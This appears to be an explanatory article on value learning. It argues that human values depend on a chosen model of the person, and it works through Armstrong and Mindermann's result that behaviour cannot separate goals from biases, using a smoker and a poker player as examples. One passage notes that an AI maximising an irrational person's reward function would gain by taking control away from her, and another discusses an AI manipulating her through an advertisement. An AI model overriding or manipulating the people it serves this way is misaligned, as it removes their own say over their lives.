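# Human values defined relative to a chosen model of the human

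## What it means for values to depend on a model of the person

Value learning is the problem of building AI that infers what people value and acts on it. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers in the field usually treat values as preferences that a person has and that a good enough method would recover from the evidence of her choices and words. This approach dominates theory and practice, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which argues for moving past it. A few researchers, chiefly Stuart Armstrong and Charlie Steiner, doubt that there is one set of preferences inside a person for a method to find. They think a person has values only relative to a model of her, which is a description that sorts what she does into pursuit of goals, systematic error and random slips. Two people who agree on every fact about her can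 therefore ascribe different values to her if they sort those facts differently.

A smoker says she wants to quit. She smokes on nine of thirty evenings, and usually says she regrets it the next morning. Perhaps she likes an occasional cigarette, has one when she wants one, and talks about quitting because her friends expect it. Or perhaps she wants to be healthy but on some evenings gives in to craving. The nine cigarettes may also be slips, with no pattern or purpose, by someone who mildly prefers to abstain. An AI system built to serve her would have reason to buy her cigarettes if her talk is insincere, and to lock them away if craving leads her to act against what she wants. If the cigarettes are only slips, a reminder on the fridge might be enough.

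Each of these readings is a *human model*, a simplified description of a person that assigns her goals, beliefs, biases and noise, and from which one can read off her values. All three have to account for her *policy*, the full rule for what she does in every situation, of which thirty evenings are a small sample. They differ in what they count as error and in the *reward function* they give her, a numerical score for how good each action is for her in each situation. A *bias* is a systematic departure, according to a model, from the behaviour that would best serve the person's goals. *Noise* is variation that a model treats as random, so that no single slip is a sign of any goal. The same craving is a bias on one reading of the smoker and an ordinary desire on another.

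The answers can be far apart, as a simple calculation shows. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a common formula for noisy choice, in which a person picks each action with probability proportional to e^(αU). U is the action's expected utility to her, and α measures how reliably she picks the better action. She chooses at random when α is zero and approaches perfect choice as α grows. Let D be how much more the smoker values abstaining than smoking. With only two options, the odds that she smokes are e^(−αD). She smokes on nine evenings and abstains on twenty-one, so the odds are about 0.43 and αD is about 0.85. If α is 1, she prefers abstinence by about 0.85 units of utility.

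Suppose that craving makes a cigarette seem better in the moment, by some amount b, than it is by her own standards. The same thirty evenings then give D = 0.85 + b. If b is 3, she prefers abstinence by 3.85 units, more than four times as strongly, but b can't be determined from the count of evenings. On the model where she is insincere, there is no single D, since she prefers smoking on nine evenings and abstaining on the others. If she had smoked on twenty-one evenings, the pure noise model would imply that she prefers smoking, while the craving model with b at 3 would imply that she still prefers abstinence, by 2.15 units. Evans and colleagues warn of this reversal. They give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and note that a model might predict such a person's behavior well and still fail to identify what she values.

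### Where the choices enter

Armstrong had stated this view by 2017. His early post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* opens with the claim that neither humans nor any other agents have values unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. He went on to build a research programme on this view, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* covered it in September 2019. The programme starts from small, context-bound preferences of the form "A is better than B". *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes how it then sorts and combines them into a utility function, a single numerical ranking of whole histories of the world.

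The other main statement comes from Steiner, an independent value learning researcher, in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts from about 2021 that he thoroughly rewrote before the end of 2022. Goodhart's law says that optimizing a measurable proxy makes it diverge from what one wanted. Steiner restates it as a divergence between rival interpretations of a person's values. He credits Armstrong with most of the underlying ideas. In the discussion under the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner says that he and Armstrong differ mainly in method. Armstrong is keener to build imperfect models of humans with existing tools and thinks the end product has to be a utility function, whereas Steiner hopes for new techniques that would learn the whole structure of such models.

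Steiner's central claim is that extracting values from a human being is theory-laden. People are physical systems that behave like agents with goals only roughly and only under some conditions, so anyone who infers a goal has already made choices that the physics doesn't settle. The original version of his introduction listed five things an inference depends on: the state of the environment, which physical system one infers the preferences of, how one makes inferences from that system, how one resolves its inconsistencies, and how one extends the result to new situations. Steiner held that no single way of doing these things is privileged and that different ways can give very different results.

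All five arise in the smoker's case. The choice of environment matters because she behaves differently among friends with a packet on the table than alone at breakfast. The choice of physical system matters because her nicotine dependence might be part of her, or it might act on her from outside, like a drug slipped into her drink. The modeller must also decide how much weight to give her words relative to her actions, and whether to side with her evening self or her morning self, or strike a compromise, when the two conflict. Finally, the model must cover situations she has never met, such as being offered a pill that permanently removes craving. She has no use for the pill if she only pretends to want to quit, but on the craving model it may be what she wants most.

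A reader of Steiner's introduction argued that preferences can vary harmlessly with environment so long as a person has a coherent set for each environment and another coherent set about which environments to be in. An AI would then check which environment the person was in before deciding what to feed her. Steiner answered that people are not coherent even within one environment. Any scheme that builds broad preferences from local ones must at some point infer the local ones from behaviour. If behaviour at that level is partly irrational, the whole problem is already present there, with no lower level to appeal to.

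He gives an everyday example from his own life, asking whether his goal is to survive. He drives a car, which is dangerous. If his goal is survival, driving is a mistake, which he makes because his culture treats it as normal and he has a poor feel for statistics. Alternatively, he may judge the risk more sensibly than that and have a more complicated goal than survival. Any change to the account of what he wants therefore requires a change to the account of where he errs, and vice versa.

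### Three claims of different strength

People who discuss this view often conflate three claims that need quite different support. The mildest is that people's values are hard to infer. The second is that several models of a person fit the evidence about equally well. The most radical is that there is no fact about a person's values beyond what the models give.

Few people dispute that values are hard to infer, and someone can accept this while still firmly believing in *true values*, a single set of values that a person has before anyone chooses a model of her. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala says that nobody has a satisfactory definition of human values and proposes defining them as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. On an account like this, the smoker's values are in her head, and the difficulty is one of measurement and theory.

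Several models of a person can fit one body of evidence equally well but not a larger one. If the smoker's nine cigarettes all followed a bad day at work, the model that treats them as random slips fits worse than the other two. Those two, which explain the smoking by craving and by ordinary desire, still fit because both can rise after a bad day. Further evidence might distinguish between them as well. Even if it never did, someone who believes in true values could reply that some facts can't be known.

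The radical claim concerns whether there is a fact about human values to discover. *Learning values, or defining them?*, which Armstrong had posted by the end of October 2017, compares two questions: whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. The teapot question has a definite answer, even though nobody has searched space to find it. The facts of the match are already well known. Maradona scored Argentina's first goal with his hand, the referee allowed it, and Argentina went through. Whether this was a proper victory depends on whether "victory" means the official result or a result within the rules, and no further facts about the match could settle that. Armstrong thinks that papers on value learning usually treat values like the teapot, describing a true reward function and a procedure for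 estimating it. In his view they have only the procedure, which works as a definition of human values.

He thinks the framing does practical harm even if true values exist. A researcher who believes in a true reward function and finds a flaw in the procedure will try to make the procedure converge better, though it is hard to converge on something nobody has defined. A researcher who treats the procedure as a definition will ask whether the definition suits its purpose.

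*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a toy agent whose goals remain ambiguous even though its entire program is known. The agent presses button B(0) until an outside observer presses a button X, then switches to B(1). Another press of X sends it back to B(0), and so on until it shuts down. It might want B(0) pressed, in which case X makes it malfunction. It might want B(1) pressed, in which case it starts out broken and X repairs it. Or it might want to press whichever button X selects, in which case it never errs. This agent is much simpler than a person, and a brain may contain structure that favours one reading, so the example shows only that complete knowledge of a system does not always settle what it wants.

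Assuming unlimited resources helps distinguish the claim that values are merely hard to infer from the claim that there is no fact about them beyond the models. *What is ambitious value learning?* treats defining the behaviour we want from an AI and computing it as separate problems, and lets a definition assume infinite computing power or any number of queries to a human. These resources should be enough if the first claim is true, but not if the second is, because someone would still have to decide what the human's answers are evidence for.

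### Is difficulty of inference all there is?

A reader of the original posts made the most direct objection to Steiner, pointing out that the five choices make a good description of a person's goals hard to find or define but don't rule out that one exists. Steiner's claim could be defended on the grounds that no model of a human as a goal-directed agent matches the human exactly, so no goals in such a model are strictly the true ones. The reader dismissed this version as true but boring. A more interesting claim would be that no such model comes close to predicting people well, but Steiner had not argued for that.

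Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against a naive framing, in which humans have a utility function and we grade an AI by comparing its results with that function. He wanted to know how to talk about misalignment without assuming a unique standard of this kind. This did not satisfy the reader, who thought Steiner was calling the framing wrong while arguing that it was too hard to apply. Steiner accepted that he had to be clearer about his claim, and the rewritten introduction mentions only a couple of the choices, as examples.

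The objection seems right about most of the list. Disagreement about how to infer or extrapolate something is no evidence that it does not exist; people once disagreed about how to infer the age of the Earth. The choice of physical system is harder to dismiss. Whether the smoker's dependence is part of her or merely afflicts her does not seem like something a better instrument could measure, and until someone decides it, the question of what *she* wants is incomplete. The demand for a proof that no model predicts well also misses Steiner's worry, which is that too many models do. *Goodhart: Endgame* puts the point more carefully than the list did. Several stories about what a person values can fit the data, and they need not be rival guesses at one true story. If even the exact state of a brain leaves room for different inferences about what its owner wants, the intuition that there is one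 set of true values cannot be the foundation for a value-learning AI. That conclusion depends on the premise about brain states, which the modeller's five choices do not establish.

Armstrong states the conclusion unconditionally. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he writes that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. He is extending the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we predict many things by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. Armstrong, however, wants to know which preferences to satisfy, and he thinks that successful prediction does not settle this. In his view, an AI could predict human behaviour perfectly, conclude that humans are fully rational, and not be wrong. He suggests that people find this hard to believe because evolution gave them all much the same machinery for empathy,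 so they interpret each other in much the same way and take the interpretation for a fact about the world. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a post on Dennett's idea, jbkjr goes further and denies that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. One commenter replied that the same holds for every statement that X is Y. If so, the argument gives no reason to think that values are less real than ordinary objects such as tables.

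Veedrac, the commenter who prompted Armstrong's post, replied with an analogy to temperature. We can map temperatures onto numbers in many ways, including scales on which hotter things get smaller numbers, yet some things are still objectively hotter than others. The existence of many possible reward functions might likewise show only that the numbers are arbitrary. We can tell that an inverted temperature scale is only a relabelling because heat flows from hot things to cold ones whatever scale we use. Veedrac's corresponding fact about preferences is that a person objectively likes things, in the sense that she really is in that emotional state. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would ascribe any specific preferences to us, and added that it is enough for us to have them in a subjective sense, through our own empathy and self-reflection. The example of the smoker suggests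 that feelings may not settle what a person prefers in the way that heat flow settles which things are hotter. She both enjoys the cigarette and regrets it, and every model of her can accept that both feelings are real, but the models differ on which feeling reflects her values.

### What a fixed model settles

Once a modeller has fixed a model, including its assumptions about error, the data determine an answer, or at least a range of answers, and people can get it wrong. So the dependence of values on a model does not imply that an AI may ascribe to people whatever values suit it. For example, if the smoker has nine cigarettes in thirty evenings, the noise formula with α at 1 implies a preference for abstinence of about 0.85 units. Anyone who calculates 3 units or miscounts the evenings has made a mistake. Similarly, Argentina won the football match by the official result, and a fan who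 denies that it won *by that standard* is wrong.

The facts also constrain which models are worth considering. A model in which the smoker wants to set fire to her house needs an elaborate account of her incompetence to explain why she fails thirty evenings in a row. Steiner holds that a story about what someone values should carry weight with an outside observer only if impersonal facts support it. He would call several models acceptable, meaning that they meet the standards in use, such as predicting well and treating the person as people want to be treated. Value learning then aims to land, in the words of *Goodhart: Endgame*, "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us". The standards themselves need a defence, and a critic may fairly ask where they come from if not from values, but some values still fall outside the blob.

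Another critic of Steiner argued that if there is no fact about what a person wants overall, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with her, and so no alignment problem. The critic added that there plainly seems to be such a fact. Steiner gave this impression little weight, because no unique combination of goals and rationality fits human behaviour. The inference is also hasty, because whether an AI serves her can still be definite relative to each model. An AI that hides the smoker's cigarettes serves her on the craving model and thwarts her on the model where she is insincere, while an AI that poisons them fails her on all three models.

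## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

An AI that poisons the smoker's cigarettes fails her under all three models, but only because nobody has proposed a model in which she wants poison. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that such a model exists and fits everything she does. They also argued that preferring simple explanations, as people normally do to dismiss far-fetched ones, would not lead an AI to the sensible models.

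Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. Most of its methods assume that a person acts optimally, or optimally apart from random slips. Real people also err systematically, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an AI could infer if it had to work out a person's goals and errors together from her behaviour.

### Planners and rewards

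The formalism starts from an environment: the states a person can be in, the actions open to her, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function R gives scores between −1 and 1, and π is a policy. The *planner* p maps a reward function to a policy, and it represents all of the person's rationality and bias. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while a planner biased towards smoking returns a policy with more smoking than is best under the reward function. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those goals and that way of pursuing them would do exactly what the person does.

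The AI is assumed to know the environment and the person's whole policy, so it can predict everything she would do and would learn nothing more by watching her. The policy includes her speech, so when she says at breakfast that she regrets last night's cigarette, that statement is also behaviour that a compatible pair must reproduce. The formal treatment allows only one action per state, but a state can contain the person's whole history, so the formalism can imitate behaviour that looks random.

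By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition.

The proof is close to a trick, but it shows that even a model in which the smoker wants to burn down her house needs only a very short explanation of why she never does it. The explanation can be that what she does has no connection with what she wants.

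Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous in other ways. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change which action is best, but this ambiguity is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. A person also reveals only some of her preferences in a single environment, but an observer can resolve this by watching her act optimally in enough different environments. Observing more environments does not resolve the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because each new situation only makes the policy longer, and a planner that ignores its input can return a long policy as easily as a short one.

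They call the result an instance of Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's claim to the rankings developers use to train AI systems. Someone who ranks answer A above answer B may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, may be conforming or confused, or may be trying to influence what the AI does later. The comparison with Hume is loose, since what the smoker wants could be a fact about her without being what ought to happen, but any conclusion about her goals still needs a premise about how they produce her actions. The probability of policy π given reward R is a sum over planners, P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), which can't be calculated until someone assigns each planner a probability.

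### Five accounts of one smoker

Suppose the smoker smokes after every bad day at work and never after an ordinary one. Her policy then has two states and two actions. The table gives five pairs compatible with this policy. The last column shows what an AI would bring about if it maximised that pair's reward function.

| Pair | What the planner does | Reward after a bad day (smoke, abstain) | Reward after an ordinary day (smoke, abstain) | What the AI would bring about |
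|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Returns her policy whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Smoking after bad days only |
| Anti-greedy planner, negative of that reward | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Smoking after ordinary days only |
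| Sensible pair | Adds 2 to the score of smoking after a bad day, then picks the higher score | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | No smoking |
| Sensible pair with both signs flipped | Reverses the sign of every reward, then proceeds like the sensible planner | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Smoking every day |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs *degenerate*. In each, one half of the pair is a copy of the policy and the other half contains almost nothing. With two states and two actions, an AI could aim for only four policies, and each of the last four rows would lead it to a different one. Knowing everything the smoker does therefore does not rule out any of the four.

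In the flipped pair, which is the strangest, she wants to smoke every evening but habitually picks the worse option. She smokes after bad days only because craving cancels that habit. Nobody would believe this about a real person, but it predicts her behaviour as accurately as the sensible pair does.

The choice of pair also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an AI shows the smoker an advertisement, and she then smokes on ordinary days too. She may be rational and value smoking once she has seen the advertisement, or her goals may be unchanged and the advertisement has made her act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an AI overrides a person's reward function R when it puts her in a situation where her own policy does badly by R. To apply this definition, someone must first decide what R is. They also point out an awkward consequence of the definition, which is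 that an irrational person already does badly by her own reward function, so an AI devoted to maximising it would gain by taking control away from her.

### How costly a wrong guess can be

An AI that can't tell which reward function is the smoker's can't rule out serious mistakes by acting cautiously. The harm is usually measured as *regret*, the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the AI's policy earns. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for a robot whose reward signal may be corrupt.

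The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. R is the reward function with the widest gap between the highest total a policy can earn, M, and the lowest, m. If the AI's policy earns V under R, it earns −V under −R. Its regret is M − V if R is correct and V − m if −R is correct. These add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

Suppose the AI can decide each evening whether the smoker smokes. Its largest possible regret for one evening is 2, which occurs when it picks an action worth −1 over one worth 1. If the AI never lets her smoke, it risks the full 2, but if it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1. Half the maximum is therefore the best regret the AI can guarantee, and it can do so without ever observing her.

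This result concerns what can be guaranteed, not what is likely. It treats a reward function on which the smoker hates breathing the same as one on which she enjoys it, and an AI with ordinary assumptions about people might do quite well. The proof also requires −R to be possible whenever R is, so it doesn't apply if we can justify excluding enough reward functions. Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the reward the robot sees and the true one. They then assumed that some states are safe from corruption and that only a few others are corrupt. The equivalent for the smoker might be to assume that whatever she does when rested and alone is what she wants. Even with their assumptions, they could construct environments in which a robot that reasons about the corruption suffers nearly the worst possible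 regret, so true assumptions can still be too weak to help.

### Why simplicity does not remove the degenerate pairs

Scientists also face endless hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually keep the simplest. Armstrong at first thought this might work for values too. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that published the paper, considered the paper's argument against simplicity the main new contribution, since the regret bound was already in the work of Everitt and colleagues.

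The argument measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. This length depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations take little code. One operation runs a planner on a reward function to get a policy. Others turn a policy into the planner that always returns it, or into the reward function that gives a reward of 1 for obeying it. Another flips the signs of both the planner and the reward function in a pair. A language is *c-reasonable* if converting any pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or into its flipped version, adds at most c bits to the program's length.

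Proposition 7 then follows. The shortest program for any pair compatible with the smoker's policy can be extended to run its planner on its reward function, which gives the policy, and then output that policy as a degenerate pair. This adds at most c bits, so all three degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. Proposition 8 holds because flipping both signs adds at most c bits and flipping them again restores the original pair. The shortest programs for the sensible pair and its opposite therefore differ in length by at most c bits.

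Double negations of this kind cause no trouble elsewhere in science, because a physical theory with two minus signs that cancel makes the same predictions as it would without them. The flipped pair also makes the same predictions as the sensible pair. But an AI that serves the smoker would take R out of the pair and maximise it alone, so the sign of R determines whether the AI helps her quit or keeps her smoking.

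Perhaps an AI should penalise programs for being slow as well as for being long. This would seem to count against the greedy pair, because its planner compares the rewards of all the actions and has to run the entire policy again to compute each reward. The indifferent planner doesn't use the reward function, so it runs about as fast as the policy does. For the greedy pair, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a planner that first inspects the reward function's program. If it detects a policy wrapped up as a reward, it extracts the policy and runs it once. Their Proposition 10 uses this planner to extend the result to two measures that count running time, though they only sketch the proof. The argument also requires a planner that can read the reward function's program, whereas an ordinary planner can only obtain the reward for a given action.

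### The step that remains a conjecture

These propositions do not show that a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs over the sensible one. If the sensible pair were itself the shortest way to generate the smoker's behaviour, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, because their shortest recipes would include the recipe for the sensible pair. That small difference can matter a good deal, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so a ten-bit lead gives odds of about a thousand to one. Armstrong and Mindermann never calculate c, and require only that it be intuitively low.

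They therefore also have to claim that the reasonable pair is much longer than the shortest compatible pair. This is their Conjecture 9, and they acknowledge that the case for it is mostly qualitative. They could hardly prove it, because by "reasonable" they mean that the pair agrees with human judgements about rationality, and nobody has formally defined that. An earlier version of the paper included the claim as an assumption in a theorem. A NeurIPS reviewer called it strong and unjustified, but then found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

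One argument for the conjecture is that a sensible pair contains an enormous amount of detail about bias. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair must specify how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects the particular person being modelled. From such a pair one can compute how far she falls short of her own goals in every state. For a degenerate pair, the same calculation gives the same answer in every state, because under such a pair she is either always perfectly successful or always as wrong as she can be.

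Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair contains information that the policy does not, because people's judgements of what is rational vary and someone has to choose one. Finally, they cite a long record of failed attempts to solve the problem. Economists tried to infer preferences directly from choices, but critics replied that failing to reach a goal does not prove that a person wanted to fail. Philosophers have also proposed methods, but these remain underdefined and disputed.

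Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, imagines someone bidding for chocolate. The announcer calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour", and mentions a random number before the bidding. The bidder offers more for milk chocolate than for dark, and more for either kind after a high number. The number may bias him, or he may enjoy naming prices close to numbers he has just heard. He may prefer milk chocolate, he may prefer dark but be misled by the pleasant word "sweet", or he may prefer dark but enjoy a chocolate more when people call it sweet. The two explanations of the number's effect and the three explanations of the higher bids for milk chocolate make six pairs with identical behaviour. Picking out one pair takes about 2.6 bits of information that the behaviour does not contain.

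Armstrong argues that more experiments would not settle whether the random number biases the bidder or he simply enjoys naming prices near it. Suppose the bidder could choose the number himself. If he enjoys naming prices near it, he might pick a low number so as to pay less. If he knows that it biases him, he might pick his own valuation to cancel the effect. But whatever he picks, one could credit him with a further taste for choosing numbers in that way. This seems contrived to us because we assume that people want money, treat one pound like another, and either know about anchoring or think that the number is irrelevant. Armstrong accepts that these assumptions are true of people, but thinks that an AI would not get them from observation alone.

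None of this proves the conjecture. A sensible pair is complex, but it need not be more complex than the policy, which is the product of an entire brain. Choosing any of the six pairs, even the simplest, takes extra information. The long failure to find an algorithm is also weak evidence, since people can take centuries to find a short answer. The conjecture depends on whether a short program could work out the smoker's biases from her policy. If her brain produces behaviour by feeding values into a planning routine, the shortest program for her behaviour may well contain both, and specifying the sensible pair would then take almost no extra information. If her behaviour comes from habits and reflexes with no division between values and planning, someone has to add that division afterwards, which makes the conjecture much more plausible.

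*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues against the view that human values are irreducibly complex. We value many things as means to others, so an AI that knew some of a person's values could infer many of the rest, including a normal attitude to large catastrophes. This might make the reward half of the sensible pair much shorter than Armstrong and Mindermann suppose. It would not shorten the planner, which contains the detail about anchoring. Inferring one value from another also assumes that people are instrumentally rational, and Theorem 1 shows that behaviour cannot establish that kind of assumption.

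### Could a better rule of simplicity work?

The formal results depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in some languages they are false. One could design a language in which the string "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs a very long program. An AI that used this language would find the right answer immediately. But the designer would have to know the sensible pair already to give it that short name, so such a language offers no way to learn values from behaviour. The dependence on language may also explain why the sensible pair feels simple. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging other people's irrationality to social skill, which seems easy to us but is very hard to write down as an algorithm.

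Limiting the complexity of only the planner, or only the reward function, does not help, because each degenerate pair has one half that is almost empty. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could still combine them by dividing the states into two groups with some simple rule and using a different pair in each. For the smoker, this could mean the indifferent planner and zero reward on ordinary days, and the greedy planner and a reward for smoking on bad days. An AI that accepted this combined pair would supply her with cigarettes after bad days and otherwise give no weight to what she did. Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that such a mixture is the simplest pair with balanced halves, but they see no reason to expect the sensible pair to be simpler. They also remark that most proposals of this kind come from a wish to get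 around the theorem, not from a principled account of planners and rewards.

A commenter under Armstrong's post on the subject said that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. He thought this fact alone was enough to discard the anti-rational and indifferent pairs, and that many such facts, along with penalties for complexity, might leave few harmful reward functions. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints eliminate many candidates. But he thought that a great many wrong ones would survive and still be simpler than the sensible pair, so that excluding them all would amount to specifying the right answer by hand. Neither counted the survivors, and how much one has to specify by hand seems to me the most important open question about the result. Even the sandwich example excludes those pairs only if one already assumes that the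 man did not want to stab himself.

Engineers use regularization, which penalises complicated models during training, rather than Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. Rohin Shah, who reposted Armstrong's piece in a series on value learning, thought the argument suggests that regularization would fail too, though the proof does not clearly extend to it.

### How people manage to read one another

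People ascribe goals and mistakes to each other all day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Theorem 1 applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what counts as a goal or an error that observation can't supply. For example, one might assume that people who regret an action soon afterwards usually did not want to do it. Together with the smoker's policy, this assumption favours the sensible pair over the greedy one.

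Experiments by Evans and colleagues fit this answer. They gave volunteers and their algorithm the same choices by a simulated agent, and asked the volunteers what the agent preferred. Where the choices fitted several sets of preferences, the algorithm could reproduce the range of explanations that people offered and predict which ones people would find plausible. But the researchers had designed the algorithm to allow for false beliefs and short-sighted planning, so it could agree with people because it started from some of the same ideas about how people go wrong. This agreement also doesn't prove that the volunteers were correct, since people with the same mistaken assumption would agree just as well.

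Armstrong and Mindermann assume in their theorem that all the evidence consists of behaviour. But a child can also compare her own cravings and regrets with what she does, and she may learn something from this that nobody could learn by watching her. To apply it to other people, she still has to assume that they resemble her. The theorem doesn't rule out that this one assumption provides most of what she needs to separate their goals from their errors.

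### Later results on what behaviour can identify

Most later mathematical work fixes the planner, or a narrow family of planners, and examines how much ambiguity about the reward function remains. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the three most common models of behaviour, one perfectly optimal and two with different kinds of randomness. Even with the model fixed, several reward functions usually fit the same policy. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility results for learning the planner and the reward together from one stream of behaviour, and add that no model of how people act will ever be completely accurate.

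The remaining ambiguity is much milder than that of Theorem 1. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes it exactly for a person who picks better actions more often by a known formula. One can choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, add it to the reward of every action in that state, subtract the discounted average of Φ over the states that the action leads to, and get the same behaviour. Suppose a cigarette tonight makes craving more likely tomorrow. An observer then can't tell from the smoker's behaviour whether she dislikes the smoking or the craving that follows. An AI that advises her in her present circumstances doesn't need to know which, because the best actions are the same either way. But if someone offered her a pill that broke the link between smoking and craving, the AI would need to know. Evidence from several environments helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice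 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if actions have sufficiently different consequences in different environments, an observer can predict behaviour in new ones without fully identifying the reward.

The ambiguity returns if the degree of rationality is also unknown. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) studies competitive games in which the players' choices contain an unknown amount of randomness. Multiplying the rewards and the randomness by the same factor leaves behaviour unchanged, so a careful player in a low-stakes game behaves just like a careless one in a high-stakes game. Similarly, the smoker's thirty evenings fixed only the product αD, so her preference for abstinence could be 0.85 units with α at 1 or 8.5 units with α at 0.1. An AI that had to weigh her wish to quit against the wishes of others would treat these two cases very differently.

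*TRAIL-IRL* (2026) extends the problem to a group of people who differ in both their rewards and how randomly they act, and proves that an observer can recover both under certain conditions. One condition is that every reward function has the same overall size. This is a sensible convention for sorting people into types, but as a claim about what people want, it implies that nobody cares more about things in general than anybody else, which no behaviour could have shown.

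All these results rule out indifferent and anti-rational planners before any data come in, so they don't contradict Theorem 1. They show how much one can infer with a strong assumption about the planner. Researchers have also tried to learn the planner itself. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work in which people perform tasks whose rewards the experimenter already knows, so that their behaviour reveals how they plan. In one driving task, the researchers estimated a driver's skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable, a normative assumption that hardly anyone would dispute. One could do the same with the smoker by paying her to play a game and assuming that she wants the money. But what the game revealed about her planner would apply to her smoking only if she makes the same kinds of mistake in both.

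## Whether the brain's own machinery picks out the right model

The proof that any reward function fits any behaviour represents a person as a rule that maps situations to actions, and leaves out how her brain produces those actions. The natural reply is to examine the brain's workings too. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this can help, and give an example from poker.

Alice holds two kings, and the five shared cards on the table include a third king and two tens. This gives her a full house, which only four tens can beat. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold is the two missing tens, but he has been playing as if he has a very strong hand. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. Perhaps she wants money and has judged from the cards that she will almost certainly win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large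 pot, and has judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but a rational Alice would call with either one.

Suppose Alice is a short computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who read the code would say that the first version wants money and the second wants Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the details of an algorithm may reveal preferences that the action does not.

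If Bob had played timidly, the first program would still have called and the second would have folded, so an observer who watched enough hands could tell them apart without reading any code. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that we could work out what a human Alice wants by watching her in other situations, but they say we would be relying on many normative assumptions. The harder test for the reply is whether we can use Alice's internals to choose between two accounts of her that agree about every hand.

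### What the variables stand for

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading the code helps only if names such as "chance of winning" mean what they seem to mean. A brain has no such names, so anyone who wants to read preferences from one must first solve part of the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of what makes an inner state stand for something in the world.

Without the names, the first program computes a number x from the cards and calls whenever x is above a half. If x is Alice's estimate of her own chance of winning, she wants money. If x is her estimate of Bob's chance, she wants him to win and judges cards very badly. Both readings fit every line of the program and every hand she will ever play. The sign reversal from the behavioural proof therefore also arises in her internal computation.

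Since x is high when Alice's cards are strong, it seems right to say that it stands for her own chance of winning. A rule that inner states stand for whatever they track would remove many bizarre readings, but applied strictly, it would also make false beliefs impossible. A smoker who badly underestimates the danger of smoking would count as having an accurate estimate of something else. A usable rule has to allow some error and limit how much, and we can't find that limit by examining the neurons. Still, assuming such a rule is a much weaker assumption than one about whether the smoker's cravings are part of her, and few people would object to it.

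### A value signal calibrated by choices

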